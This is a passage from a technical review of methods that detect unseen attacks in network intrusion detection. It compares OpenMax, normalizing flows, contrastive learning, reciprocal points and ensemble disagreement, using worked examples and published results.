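The Platt version was slightly ahead when w was zero, but the W-SVM was ahead by the time w reached 7%, and its lead grew as w increased further. Cruz and colleagues present this as a check of the theory rather than an assessment of a deployable system, because the data was already very old.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, had already applied Weibull fits to neural networks that classify images. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax and adds an "unknown" class:

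1. For each known class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new input, measure its distance d from the average of each of the α classes with the highest logits. Convert each distance to F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ come from the fit for that class. F is near 0 at ordinary distances and near 1 beyond the edge of the class.
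4. Multiply the logit of the class ranked i by 1 − F(d) × (α − i)/α. Add up everything removed in this way and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one.

(The algorithm as printed has 1 − F where step 4 needs F, which would make nearby inputs look unknown. The accompanying explanation makes the intended direction clear.)

The earlier flow had logits of 6 for benign, 1 for port scan and 0 for denial of service, and softmax gave benign a probability of 0.991. If F is 0.9 for both benign and port scan and α is 3, the benign logit shrinks to 6 × (1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 2.4, and the port scan logit to 1 × (1 − 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.7. The unknown class receives the total removed from these two logits, 3.9. After softmax, the flow has a probability of 0.78 of being unknown and 0.17 of being benign.

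The 0.78 depends heavily on the setting α, although it looks like a probability of novelty. With α at 2 instead of 3, the same flow gets 0.33 for unknown and 0.59 for benign. Bendale and Boult chose α and the other settings with the help of a sample of images from outside the known classes, but they acknowledge that nobody can optimise a threshold experimentally over every input that might turn up. *MetaMax* (2022), which presents a later variant of OpenMax, points out that conventional calibration methods assume every input belongs to a known class, so ordinary recalibration does not settle which figure is right.

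The image recognition test of OpenMax used 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from unseen ones and 15,000 "fooling" images, which researchers had generated to provoke confident errors. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. But it was unlikely to reject an unseen class that was a close variant of a known one, such as another species of shark.

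### Normalizing flows and the SAFE-NID safeguard

A Gaussian describes a class as a single ellipsoid, and OpenMax describes it by distances from a single average. If benign traffic forms two separate clusters, both methods may treat the empty space between them as familiar. A normalizing flow can learn more complicated shapes. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with network flows. It is a chain of invertible functions, f, trained to turn the data h into a simple Gaussian. The density of the original data is then

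log p(h) = log p_Gaussian(f(h)) + log |det(∂f/∂h)|

The last term corrects for how f stretches or squeezes the space. If f is the natural logarithm of one positive feature, a value of 7.39 becomes 2, where the standard Gaussian density is 0.054. The logarithm has a slope of 1/7.39 at 7.39, so the density of the original value is 0.054 / 7.39, or about 0.007.

Each function in the chain must be flexible but easy to invert. The type that Matejek and colleagues use in SAFE-NID splits the data into halves h₁ and h₂ and changes only the first:

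u₁ = h₁ × exp(a·tanh(s(h₂))) + t(h₂), and u₂ = h₂

Here s and t are small neural networks, and the constant a limits the stretching. Because h₂ passes through unchanged, a program can recompute s(h₂) and t(h₂) and undo the operation exactly. Shuffling the features between steps lets every feature influence the others. Matejek and colleagues stack 20 of these steps.

Their safeguard works alongside a packet classifier that has already been trained. They record the values in one hidden layer for the training packets, then train one normalizing flow on the values from benign packets and another on those from attacks. When a new packet arrives, the classifier labels it, and the safeguard calculates the packet's density under the flow for that label only. A packet labelled benign therefore counts as familiar only if it resembles benign training packets, not if it resembles a known attack.

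They tested the safeguard on the three withheld attacks for which the transformer's softmax scores had AUROCs of only 0.19 to 0.40. These are the AUROCs for the best layer of each network:

| Withheld attack | Transformer, normalizing flow | Transformer, Mahalanobis | Convolutional network, normalizing flow | Fully connected network, normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-Patator | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.806 | 0.864 |
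| Infiltration | 0.967 | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.882 |
| SSH-Patator | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.709 | 0.912 |

With the transformer, the much simpler Mahalanobis distance does almost as well as the normalizing flow, so most of the improvement comes from using a hidden layer instead of the output. But a hidden layer is not always better. For SSH-Patator on the convolutional network, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.782, above the safeguard's 0.709. Matejek and colleagues point out that these password-guessing packets are short, so most of the network's 1,500 input bytes are zeros, which makes many of its features redundant.

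The choice of layer has a large effect on the number of attacks caught. This table shows the share of unseen attack packets that the transformer's safeguard flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of familiar packets:

| Withheld attack | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-Patator | 100% | 92.7% | 58.8% |
| Infiltration | 63.2% | 77.9% | 56.1% |
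| SSH-Patator | 100% | 84.6% | 45.5% |

The last layer's AUROCs were still 0.93 to 0.95, so they reflect little of this decline. The best layer also differs between attacks, and a defender cannot choose it for an unseen attack because there are no results to compare. Using the first layer for every attack would be reasonable, but it would lower detection of Infiltration from 78% to 63%.

A 5% false alarm rate on familiar packets is also a heavy burden. The FTP-Patator test had about 1,624 familiar packets for every attack packet, so even with perfect detection there were about 81 false alarms per attack packet. Speed is less of an obstacle, since the normalizing flow adds at most 40 microseconds to the transformer's 2,418 microseconds per packet.

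The safeguard can also detect traffic from a different network. Matejek and colleagues trained the transformer on one dataset and scored packets from another, half of which were benign. The normalizing flow separated the new dataset from familiar traffic with an AUROC of 0.926 for CIC-IDS2017 and 0.958 for UNSW-NB15.

### CLAD and CLOSR: training the distances

SAFE-NID and OpenMax measure distances in a network trained only to classify. Contrastive learning instead trains the network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

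Wilkie and colleagues developed two methods of this kind. The first, CLAD, separates benign traffic from attacks. It maps each flow to a point z on a sphere of radius 1, usually in many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two points is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A rescaled distance runs from 0 to 1:

d(z, z′) = (1 − z·z′) / 2

The derivation of the training loss starts from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. Its density at z is proportional to exp(−κ d(z, μ)), where μ is the central direction and a larger κ means a tighter cluster. Benign flows have one such distribution, with centre μ, and known attacks have another, with centre ν. Training should make each benign flow much more likely under the first than under the second. The negative logarithm of that likelihood ratio is, apart from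 a constant,

κ₀ d(z, μ) − κ₁ d(z, ν)

Minimising it moves benign flows towards μ and away from ν. Recomputing both centres from the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so Wilkie and colleagues substitute average distances to the flows in the current training batch. They also make the two κ values equal and square the terms, so that badly placed pairs count for more. For each benign flow z, the loss becomes

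L(z) = average of d(z, b)² over other benign flows b + average of (1 − d(z, a))² over known attacks a

For example, suppose z has a cosine of 0.8 with the only other benign flow and −0.6 with the only attack. The distances are 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss reaches zero when the benign flows point in the same direction and the attack points in the opposite direction.

CLAD's loss has no term that compares one attack with another. It uses known attacks only to help mark out benign traffic, and Wilkie and colleagues argue that CLAD can therefore detect new attacks that don't resemble old ones. CLAD scores a flow by its negative cosine similarity to the benign centre. On the two tiny withheld classes in Lycos2017, it had an average AUROC of 0.997, against 0.936 for the best of ten other models. At the threshold that catches 95% of the attacks, it would raise about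 5,300 false alarms per million benign flows, compared with about 119,000 for that model.

The second method, CLOSR, also classifies known attacks. It gives each known class c its own sphere and applies the CLAD loss there, with class c replacing benign traffic. Let q_c be the cosine between a flow and the centre of class c on that sphere. After training, a flow from a known class should have q_c near +1 for its own class and near −1 for all the others.

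Wilkie and colleagues assume that unseen attacks, which the training never positioned, point in random directions. The cosines then follow from the geometry:

1. Rotate the sphere so that the class centre lies along the first axis. The cosine q_c is now the first coordinate of a random point on the sphere.
2. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average of q_c is 0.
3. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so the average of q_c² is 1/n. This is the variance of q_c.
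4. With many dimensions, q_c approximately follows a Gaussian distribution. With 64 dimensions, its standard deviation is 0.125, and about 95% of unseen attacks should have cosines between −0.25 and 0.25.

The logarithm of this Gaussian density is −n q_c²/2 plus a constant, so a flow fits the pattern for unseen attacks best when q_c² is near zero. For a known flow, q_c² is near 1 on every sphere, because squaring removes the difference between +1 and −1. CLOSR averages these squares:

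s(x) = −Σ_c P(y = c | x, y ∈ 𝒴) × q_c²

The weights come from a softmax over the cosines. The score is near −1 for known traffic and near 0 for unseen attacks. With three classes, a flow with cosines of 0.95, −0.90 and −0.97 scores −0.90, while one with cosines of 0.10, −0.20 and 0.05 scores −0.02.

CLOSR averaged an open-set AUC of 0.974 over 20 training runs. This metric is the AUROC for separating unseen classes from known ones. The best competitor, which combines an autoencoder with a random forest, scored 0.801, and OpenMax scored 0.720. CLOSR's gain over OpenMax on unseen attacks came with almost no loss of accuracy on known classes (99.53%, compared with 99.56% for OpenMax).

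The probabilities are badly underconfident, even though the ranking is good. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which limits how high a softmax probability can go. With the 12 known classes in this test, even a perfect match, with +1 on its own sphere and −1 on the other 11, gets a probability of only e / (e + 11/e), or about 0.40, yet the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

Squaring also discards the cosine's sign. A flow with a cosine of −0.95 on every sphere belongs to none of the known classes, but it scores −0.90, the same as a well-recognised flow. An unseen attack could have such cosines if every sphere's training pushed it to the "not this class" side.

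### RPM-Net and reciprocal points

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPM-NET*, reverse the usual arrangement. For each known class k, their network learns a "reciprocal point" P_k, which represents what the class is not. An input belongs to the class whose reciprocal point is furthest away. The distance combines straight-line distance and direction:

d(z, P_k) = ‖z − P_k‖² / m − cos(z, P_k)

Here z is the input's position in the network's feature space and m is the number of dimensions. Training pushes the known classes outward, away from their reciprocal points, but penalizes distances beyond a learned radius. This should leave the centre of the space empty for unseen attacks. The novelty test uses the largest distance, s(x) = max_k d(z, P_k), and labels the input unknown if s(x) is below a threshold.

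Suppose there are two dimensions, with the reciprocal point for port scans at (−1, 0) and the one for denial of service at (1, 0). A flow at (3, 0) has distances of 9 and 1 from these points, so the model classifies it as a port scan, the class whose reciprocal point is farther away. A flow at (0.2, 0.1) has distances of about 1.6 and −0.6, and a threshold of 5 would mark it as unknown because both distances are below 5.

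The test on CIC-IDS2017 used five known classes and four unseen ones. RPM-Net had an AUROC of 0.9601, and the extreme value machine, an older method based on extreme value theory, had 0.9600. They differed far more on the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged inputs really belong to unseen classes. RPM-Net reached 0.652 and the extreme value machine 0.297, so an analyst working down from the top of RPM-Net's list would generally meet fewer false alarms. Adding a training term that makes each class more compact raised RPM-Net's AUROC to 0.974. On UNSW-NB15, with three unseen classes, the same term raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.885.

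RPM-Net's rule can accept a flow as a known class even when it is far from the training data. In the example above, a flow at (30, 0) would have a distance of about 482 from the port scan reciprocal point, so the rule would accept it as a port scan even more readily than the flow at (3, 0). The penalty on large distances applies only to training examples, and the published rule sets no upper limit on distance. The rule therefore detects unseen attacks only if they fall near the centre.

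### Are new attacks far away?

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods easily detect very unusual inputs but give inputs near the known classes much the same scores as familiar data. This weakness can be dangerous in network security, because attackers benefit from looking like ordinary users.

Wilkie and colleagues found that unseen attacks can lie close to benign traffic in a trained CLAD model. They measured each flow's cosine distance from the benign centre on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means a right angle. The average distance was 0.004 for benign flows (equivalent to about 5 degrees), 1.92 for known attacks (about 157 degrees) and 0.043 for two attack classes withheld from training (about 17 degrees).

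Wilkie and colleagues consider this consistent with the right angles that CLOSR assumes, but 17 degrees is far from 90. The unseen attacks were far closer to benign traffic than to the known attacks. CLAD can still rank them correctly because benign flows cluster even more tightly, but a threshold halfway between benign traffic and the known attacks would miss nearly all the unseen ones. A separate measurement gives the right-angle assumption some support: the unseen attacks spread over many more dimensions than the known traffic did. They may be scattered around a point close to benign traffic.

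Whether an attack counts as far away also depends on how the distance is measured. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, trained a network on benign flows and three attacks from a 2018 successor to CIC-IDS2017. They then compared several novelty scores computed from the same two-dimensional layer, with thresholds chosen to accept about 95% of known traffic. These are the shares of some unseen attacks that three of the scores flagged:

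| Unseen attack | Distance to the 25th nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance | Closeness to class centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 100% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 1.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Slowloris | 78.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Web attacks | 46.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 97.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| UDP flood | 100% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The nearest-neighbour score detected almost all the botnet traffic and almost none of the slow HTTP attack, while the Mahalanobis score did the opposite. Corsini and Yang tuned the Mahalanobis score with examples of other attacks that were absent from training, which gave it some advantage.

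The nearest-neighbour score missed the slow HTTP attack, but this may be less serious than it looks. The network had trained on FTP password guessing, and the two attacks seem similar in this dataset. In another test, where neither was in the training data, each score flagged the two attacks at nearly the same rate. If the classifier labels a slow HTTP flow as password guessing, the analyst still gets an alert, though it names the wrong attack.

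Nearest-neighbour distance is not the best choice for every neural network. In CLAD, it had an AUROC of 0.645 on validation data, compared with 0.9996 for distance from the benign centre. CLAD's training gathers benign traffic around a single centre, and Wilkie and colleagues believe this makes the centre a better reference point than individual neighbours. Corsini and Yang likewise found that training a network to gather flows around class centres raised the Mahalanobis score's overall detection rate from 20.7% to 48.5% in the test above, but lowered the nearest-neighbour score's from 83.9% to 74.2%.

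They also tried flagging a flow whenever any of twelve combinations of score and network flagged it. This caught 93% to 99% of unseen attacks in their three tests but also flagged up to 36% of benign validation traffic.

Methods that estimate density show similar trade-offs. *MI²DAS* (Lian and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tried to separate known from unknown attacks on industrial devices. A Gaussian mixture was best at recognising known attacks, accepting 81.3% of them. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with that around its neighbours, was best at flagging unknown attacks, catching 88.2%. These figures come from two different methods, so they do not describe the performance of a single detector.

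Some attacks can't be detected by any distance measure on a given set of features. Corsini and Yang left Infiltration out of their evaluation because neither the classifier nor the novelty scores could detect it from their 20 flow features. Matejek and colleagues used packet contents to detect an attack of the same name in CIC-IDS2017, with an AUROC of 0.967. The two experiments used different datasets and networks, but the results suggest that packet contents can reveal an attack that flow statistics don't.

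Feature collapse causes the same problem inside the network. If a layer gives a benign flow and an attack identical values, no distance or density model computed from that layer can separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) generalizes this objection to methods that rely on a classifier's features, because they test whether an input has unusual features rather than whether it comes from a different distribution. Some errors are unavoidable when the answers to those two questions differ.

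### Why a likelihood is not a class probability

CLAD estimates how likely a flow would be if it were benign. To turn this into the probability that the flow is benign, Wilkie and colleagues would need the overall probability of the flow, which covers every way in which it could have arisen:

P(x) = Σ_c P(x | c) P(c) + P(x | unseen) P(unseen)

The sum runs over the known classes c, and P(c) is how common each class is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the flow is benign is the benign term divided by P(x). We can estimate the terms for the known classes from training data, but not the last term. Leaving it out assumes that unseen classes do not exist, which is the closed-world assumption.

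Suppose that, for one flow, the benign term is 0.0099 and the terms for all known attacks add up to 0.0001. With the same flow and the same model of benign traffic, the probability that the flow is benign is 99% if the unseen term is zero, 90% if it is 0.001, and only 10% if it is 0.09.

CLOSR assumes that unseen attacks spread evenly over each sphere, which gives a value for P(x | unseen). The distances measured in CLAD cast doubt on that assumption, and even if it were correct, P(unseen), the frequency of unseen attacks, would still be unknown. A normalizing flow doesn't supply P(unseen) either, because a more accurate density for benign traffic improves only the known part of the sum.

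## Confidence from disagreement between models

Disagreement methods pass each flow to several models that all fit the training data, and treat conflicting predictions as a sign of an unseen class. Unlike similarity scores, these methods do not need a description of the known classes. A poor description can make a new attack look familiar.

Models that agree on the training data can still disagree on inputs unlike any training example, because training does not determine their predictions there. Suppose every benign flow in the training data is short and small, and every attack is long and large. Model A flags long flows and model B flags large ones, so both classify the training data perfectly. If a new flow is long but small, A predicts an attack and B predicts benign traffic, which is a reason to have an analyst look at it. But if a new attack is short and small, both models label it benign,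 so comparing them does not reveal the attack.

### Votes, variance and mutual information

The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of models that vote for the most popular class. If 18 of 25 models vote "benign", the vote share is 0.72. The vote share ignores how confident each model is, so two models that put the probability of an attack at 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, while two that put it at 0.01 and 0.40 count as agreeing.

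The variance of the predicted probabilities handles both cases better. It is 0.0001 for the first pair and 0.038 for the second. With many classes, however, each class has its own variance, so researchers often use a measure based on entropy instead. The entropy of a prediction is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. It is 0 bits when a model is certain and 1 bit when it divides its probability evenly between two classes. The disagreement is then

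disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty in the individual models' predictions, which Talpini and colleagues identify with aleatoric uncertainty (noise or ambiguity in the data). Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from differences between the models, called mutual information. If someone picked a model at random and drew a label from its prediction, the mutual information would be how many bits you would learn about the label by finding out which model was picked.

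Here are three cases with two models:

| Probability of "benign" | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty of the models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models give 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One gives 1, the other gives 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both give 0.99, but the flow is an unseen attack | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

When both models give 0.5, they agree that the flow is ambiguous, perhaps because two known classes overlap. When one gives 1 and the other 0, both are certain but they contradict each other, which disagreement methods are designed to detect. When both give 0.99 to an unseen attack, total uncertainty and disagreement are both too low to flag it. No threshold can fix this, because one that flagged zero disagreement would flag every flow.

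Many ensembles do not measure disagreement. For example, one baseline in *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) averages the predictions of five networks and uses the highest average probability as its confidence score. That score is 0.5 in both of the first two cases, so it does not distinguish ambiguity from contradiction. A good result from an ensemble therefore does not always show that disagreement is a useful signal.

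### Where the different models come from

The most direct approach is a **deep ensemble**, in which engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the results. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that several independent benchmarks have made deep ensembles the standard for other methods to beat, including for out-of-distribution detection. It adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

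Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, so each pass through the network uses a different subset of units. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) makes 20 passes, with dropout only before the last layer. All 20 passes then share the same features, so if feature collapse has already made an attack look benign, disagreement between the passes won't reveal it.

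The amount of disagreement also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes this as the main reason the method's uncertainty estimates are less well calibrated than those of ensembles. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik compared Monte Carlo dropout with Bayesian methods in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) and found a more basic problem. Monte Carlo dropout did not reproduce the Bayesian models' increase in uncertainty outside the range of the training data and in gaps within it, which is where a novelty score most needs to rise.

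A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Its prediction is an average over all possible weights w, given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. A common approximation, variational inference, gives each weight a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The program then draws several sets of weights from these curves and compares the predictions each set produces.

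A random forest already contains different models, because each tree trains on a random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the examples on average, so the trees place their thresholds differently. The entropy formula applies to each tree's class probabilities just as it does to those from neural networks.

Language models can also supply the disagreement, as *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation* (2026) proposes.

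### Perturbed parameters and a reversed signal

It is also possible to make several models by adding random noise to the weights of one trained network. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, do this for traffic from industrial control systems. The noise in each layer is proportional to the spread of that layer's weights. They run seven or nine noisy copies and calculate

μ(x) = ‖ g(average prediction of the noisy copies) − g(original prediction) ‖, with g(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

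Zhao and colleagues found that known classes changed more under noise than unseen attacks did, the opposite of what one would expect. Their system therefore labels a flow unknown if μ is at or below a threshold.

This may be partly because μ measures how far the average prediction moves, not how much the copies differ. Suppose the original network gives a flow a 0.5 probability of being benign, and two noisy copies give 0.2 and 0.8. The copies disagree by 0.28 bits, but their average is still 0.5, so μ is zero. If the original gives 0.9 and both copies give 0.6, the copies agree, but μ is about 2.5. Zhao and colleagues expect the outputs for unknown inputs to fluctuate around an average change of zero, which would produce a low μ even when the copies disagree.

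Their full system has two further stages. It takes the flows that the noise test labelled unknown and uses them as training examples for a classifier that looks for more unknown flows, and then repeats the step with a decision tree. In the test, half the classes in each dataset were unknown. These are the shares of all flows that each method handled correctly, including two methods based on similarity:

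| Dataset | Noise test alone | OpenMax | Gaussian prototypes | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | 71.96% | 72.27% | 59.29% | 99.96% |
| GAS | 72.96% | 74.50% | 89.05% | 95.27% |
| ELECTRA | 99.65% | 63.94% | 86.69% | 99.66% |

The noise test alone is slightly worse than OpenMax on two datasets and far better on the third. Most of the full system's success on SCADA and GAS comes from the later stages, which train on unlabelled flows from the test set. A deployed detector could train this way only after collecting a batch of traffic that contained the new attacks.

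Zhao and colleagues also chose the settings for each dataset using validation data that included a fifth of the unknown-class samples. The best noise level ranged from 0.3 times the spread of the weights on GAS to 4 times on SCADA, and a defender would have to set it without any samples from the unknown classes.

### Disagreement and similarity on the same test

In 2024, Talpini and colleagues published one of the more useful comparisons, using CIC-IDS2017 and a version of ToN-IoT, a dataset with nine kinds of attack in traffic from internet-connected devices. They withheld about 30%, 60% and 80% of each dataset's classes from training, always keeping the most common classes in the training data. They tested with equal numbers of flows from each withheld class so that one large class could not dominate the result.

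They compared ordinary networks with a Bayesian network that makes 10 passes and a random forest with 25 trees. They also tested a similarity method, a network that scores each flow by its density among the training features.

Besides AUROC, they report the average share of unseen flows detected as the false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 20%. On this measure, a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The results below are averages over the three sets of withheld classes.

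| Method | ToN-IoT, low false alarms | ToN-IoT, AUROC | CIC-IDS2017, low false alarms | CIC-IDS2017, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary network, energy score | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Feature density | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Bayesian network | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
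| Bayesian network with distance correction | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Both disagreement (the Bayesian network) and similarity (feature density) clearly beat the ordinary network's softmax entropy, but neither consistently beats the other. The Bayesian network is slightly ahead on ToN-IoT and behind on CIC-IDS2017. Even within ToN-IoT, the order depends on which classes are withheld. At low false-alarm rates, feature density scored 0.65 against the Bayesian network's 0.61 with three classes withheld, but the Bayesian network scored 0.72 against 0.56 with eight withheld.

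The forest performed best at low false-alarm rates on both datasets, although its AUROC was unremarkable. On CIC-IDS2017, it still detected only about 41% of unseen flows on average in that range, and a false-alarm rate near 20% would overwhelm analysts.

The last row of the table combines the two approaches. Talpini and colleagues point out that simple Bayesian networks can be overconfident even far from the training data. They therefore measure the Mahalanobis distance d between a flow's features and the training average. If d is above a threshold d̃, which 99.5% of validation flows do not exceed, they add this amount to the disagreement:

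δ(d) = 2ε × [sigmoid(d/d̃ − 1) − 1/2]

ε is the largest possible entropy, 1 bit with two known classes, and the method caps the total uncertainty at ε. At twice the threshold distance, δ is 0.46 bits. If both models gave an unseen attack a 0.99 probability of being benign, the corrected score would rise from 0 to 0.46 bits, but only if the attack was that far from the known traffic.

The correction came with gains of 0.06 and 0.09 at low false-alarm rates. Some of the improvement may come from connections that Talpini and colleagues also added to the network, which help it preserve distances between inputs.

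For known classes, the accuracy of the Bayesian networks and the forest rose steadily as they rejected more of their least confident predictions. The accuracy of the ordinary networks eventually fell, because some of their most confident predictions were wrong.

The study also reports expected calibration errors (ECE), but these are hard to believe. On ToN-IoT, the forest was right 98.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.817. Under the usual definition, its average confidence could then be at most about 0.20, close to the 0.14 it would have if it gave all seven known classes equal probability. Talpini and colleagues probably calculated ECE differently, so the figure is not good evidence about whether disagreement improves calibration.

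### Newer comparisons of ensembles and single models

Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, combined an ensemble of ten networks with LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. They trained the system on a general collection of harmless and malicious Windows program files. When they tested it on packed files, whose contents have been compressed or disguised, accuracy fell from more than 99% to 72%. Packing changes how files look, but the test did not withhold any attack classes from training.

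The system accepts a prediction or rejects it for further examination. When it used predicted probabilities to decide, its rate of accepting wrong predictions on the packed files was 22.8%. Using uncertainty measures from the ensemble lowered the rate to 16%. However, Yumlembam and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the average entropy of the networks and the entropy of their average prediction. The disagreement measure is the difference between these two entropies, and it was less useful than either one alone.

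On familiar files, the ensemble's uncertainty measures performed worse than a simple threshold on calibrated probabilities. That threshold accepted 281,026 correct predictions and 96 wrong ones. Thresholding the uncertainty measures directly accepted at most 270,107 correct predictions and at least 233 wrong ones.

Zoppi and Popov (2025), in *Confidence ensembles*, use confidence to build the ensemble. In their boosting method, each new model trains mostly on examples the previous one was not confident about. They tested it on 23 datasets, 12 of them for network intrusion, and removed attack or fault categories from training to imitate unexpected inputs. They report that their ensembles were significantly more robust to these inputs than other classifiers for tabular data. But the ensembles average their members' predictions and can give more weight to confident members, so this result supports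 combining models, not using disagreement to detect unexpected inputs.

A single model can sometimes do as well as an ensemble. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tested how well networks detect images from outside their known classes. When those images were pictures of house numbers, an ensemble of five networks scored 84.8 out of 100 and a specially designed single network scored 91.6. When the images were more like the training data, the ensemble scored 89.2 and the single network 89.3. It is unclear whether this holds for network traffic.

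### A second model that predicts errors

In *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) use one model to classify packets and a second to predict whether the first is wrong. The classifier, XGBoost, uses features that a neural network has extracted. To train the second model, Tran and colleagues run the classifier on labelled packets it did not train on and mark each prediction as correct or incorrect. The most successful version of the second model receives the packet's features and an estimate of how much each one contributed to the classifier's decision.

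They withheld denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and Slowloris from ACI-IoT-2023, a newer dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. They compared the second model with two measures taken from the classifier, the gap between its two highest probabilities and the entropy of its prediction.

| Test | Probability gap | Entropy | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, AUROC | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.745 |
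| CIC-IDS2017, unseen attacks caught at 5% false alarms | 21.2% | 21.2% | 14.5% |
| ACI-IoT-2023, AUROC | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.938 |
| ACI-IoT-2023, unseen attacks caught at 5% false alarms | 43.5% | 46.2% | 59.0% |

Tran and colleagues conclude that second models consistently do better than simple scores. That is true of the AUROCs, but on CIC-IDS2017 the second model caught about a third fewer unseen attacks at the stricter threshold.

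The mix of packets in the test may be partly responsible. The classifier had misclassified about one in six of the known packets, far more than in normal use. A model trained to find errors should give these packets high scores, but here they count as false alarms because they belong to known classes. They could use up the 5% allowance for false alarms before the threshold is low enough to catch many unseen attacks. The mix cannot be the whole explanation, since the second model did better on ACI-IoT-2023, which had the same mix.

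A more basic limit is that all the errors in the method's training data involve known classes, such as mistaking one attack for another. An unseen attack will therefore get a high score only if it resembles the cases the classifier got wrong.

### When every model is wrong together

In practice, the models' errors on unfamiliar flows are not independent, because the models learn from the same examples. If the errors were independent, a few models would often be enough to reveal an unseen attack through disagreement. For example, if each of five models had a 50% chance of labelling the attack benign, all five would do so only 3% of the time. But if each had a 90% chance, all five would do so 59% of the time, and checking for disagreement would miss most of the attacks even with independent errors.

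For example, if FTP-Patator is withheld from CIC-IDS2017, the rule "port 21 means harmless" fits the remaining data perfectly, so every network in an ensemble could learn it, whatever its starting weights. Training each network on a random resample would not help, because every resample would also lack malicious packets on that port.

Such errors can be very consistent. Wilkie and colleagues' 20 networks had an average AUROC of 0.072 on Heartbleed, so at least 18 of them must have scored below 0.5. Wilkie and colleagues did not measure disagreement between these networks, but averaging their predictions would probably not have corrected the ranking.

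Zoppi and Popov warn that powerful models may converge on nearly the same solution, in which case combining them in an ensemble helps little. They recommend training each member on a different, fairly small subset of the data. Using different subsets of features can also help, although it cannot add information that the data lacks.

Some new attacks also look like ordinary traffic. Jibunoh and colleagues point out that a zero-day attack exploits a new vulnerability but may not produce a new pattern of traffic. Such an attack can fall in a region with many benign examples, where all the models are likely to agree that it is benign.

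Disagreement can also cause false alarms. Models may disagree about traffic from a harmless new application, or from a known class that had too few training examples to make them agree.

### The cost of running several models

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the training, memory and computation of one network. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) lists memory demand among the main criticisms of deep ensembles. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), a Bayesian neural network has twice as many trainable parameters as an ordinary one, because each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation, while Monte Carlo dropout adds none. Both methods still need several passes through the network for each input.

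Talpini and colleagues measured these costs on a workstation with an eight-core processor:

| Method | Training time on CIC-IDS2017 | Time per flow | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees | about 40 seconds | about 1 microsecond | about 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary network | about 200 seconds | about 2 microseconds | about 500,000 |
| Bayesian network, 10 passes | about 250 seconds | about 20 microseconds | about 50,000 |

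The forest was the fastest of the three even though it contains 25 models, because following a few thresholds down a tree takes very little computation. It also did best at low false-alarm rates, so it is a sensible first choice for flow records.

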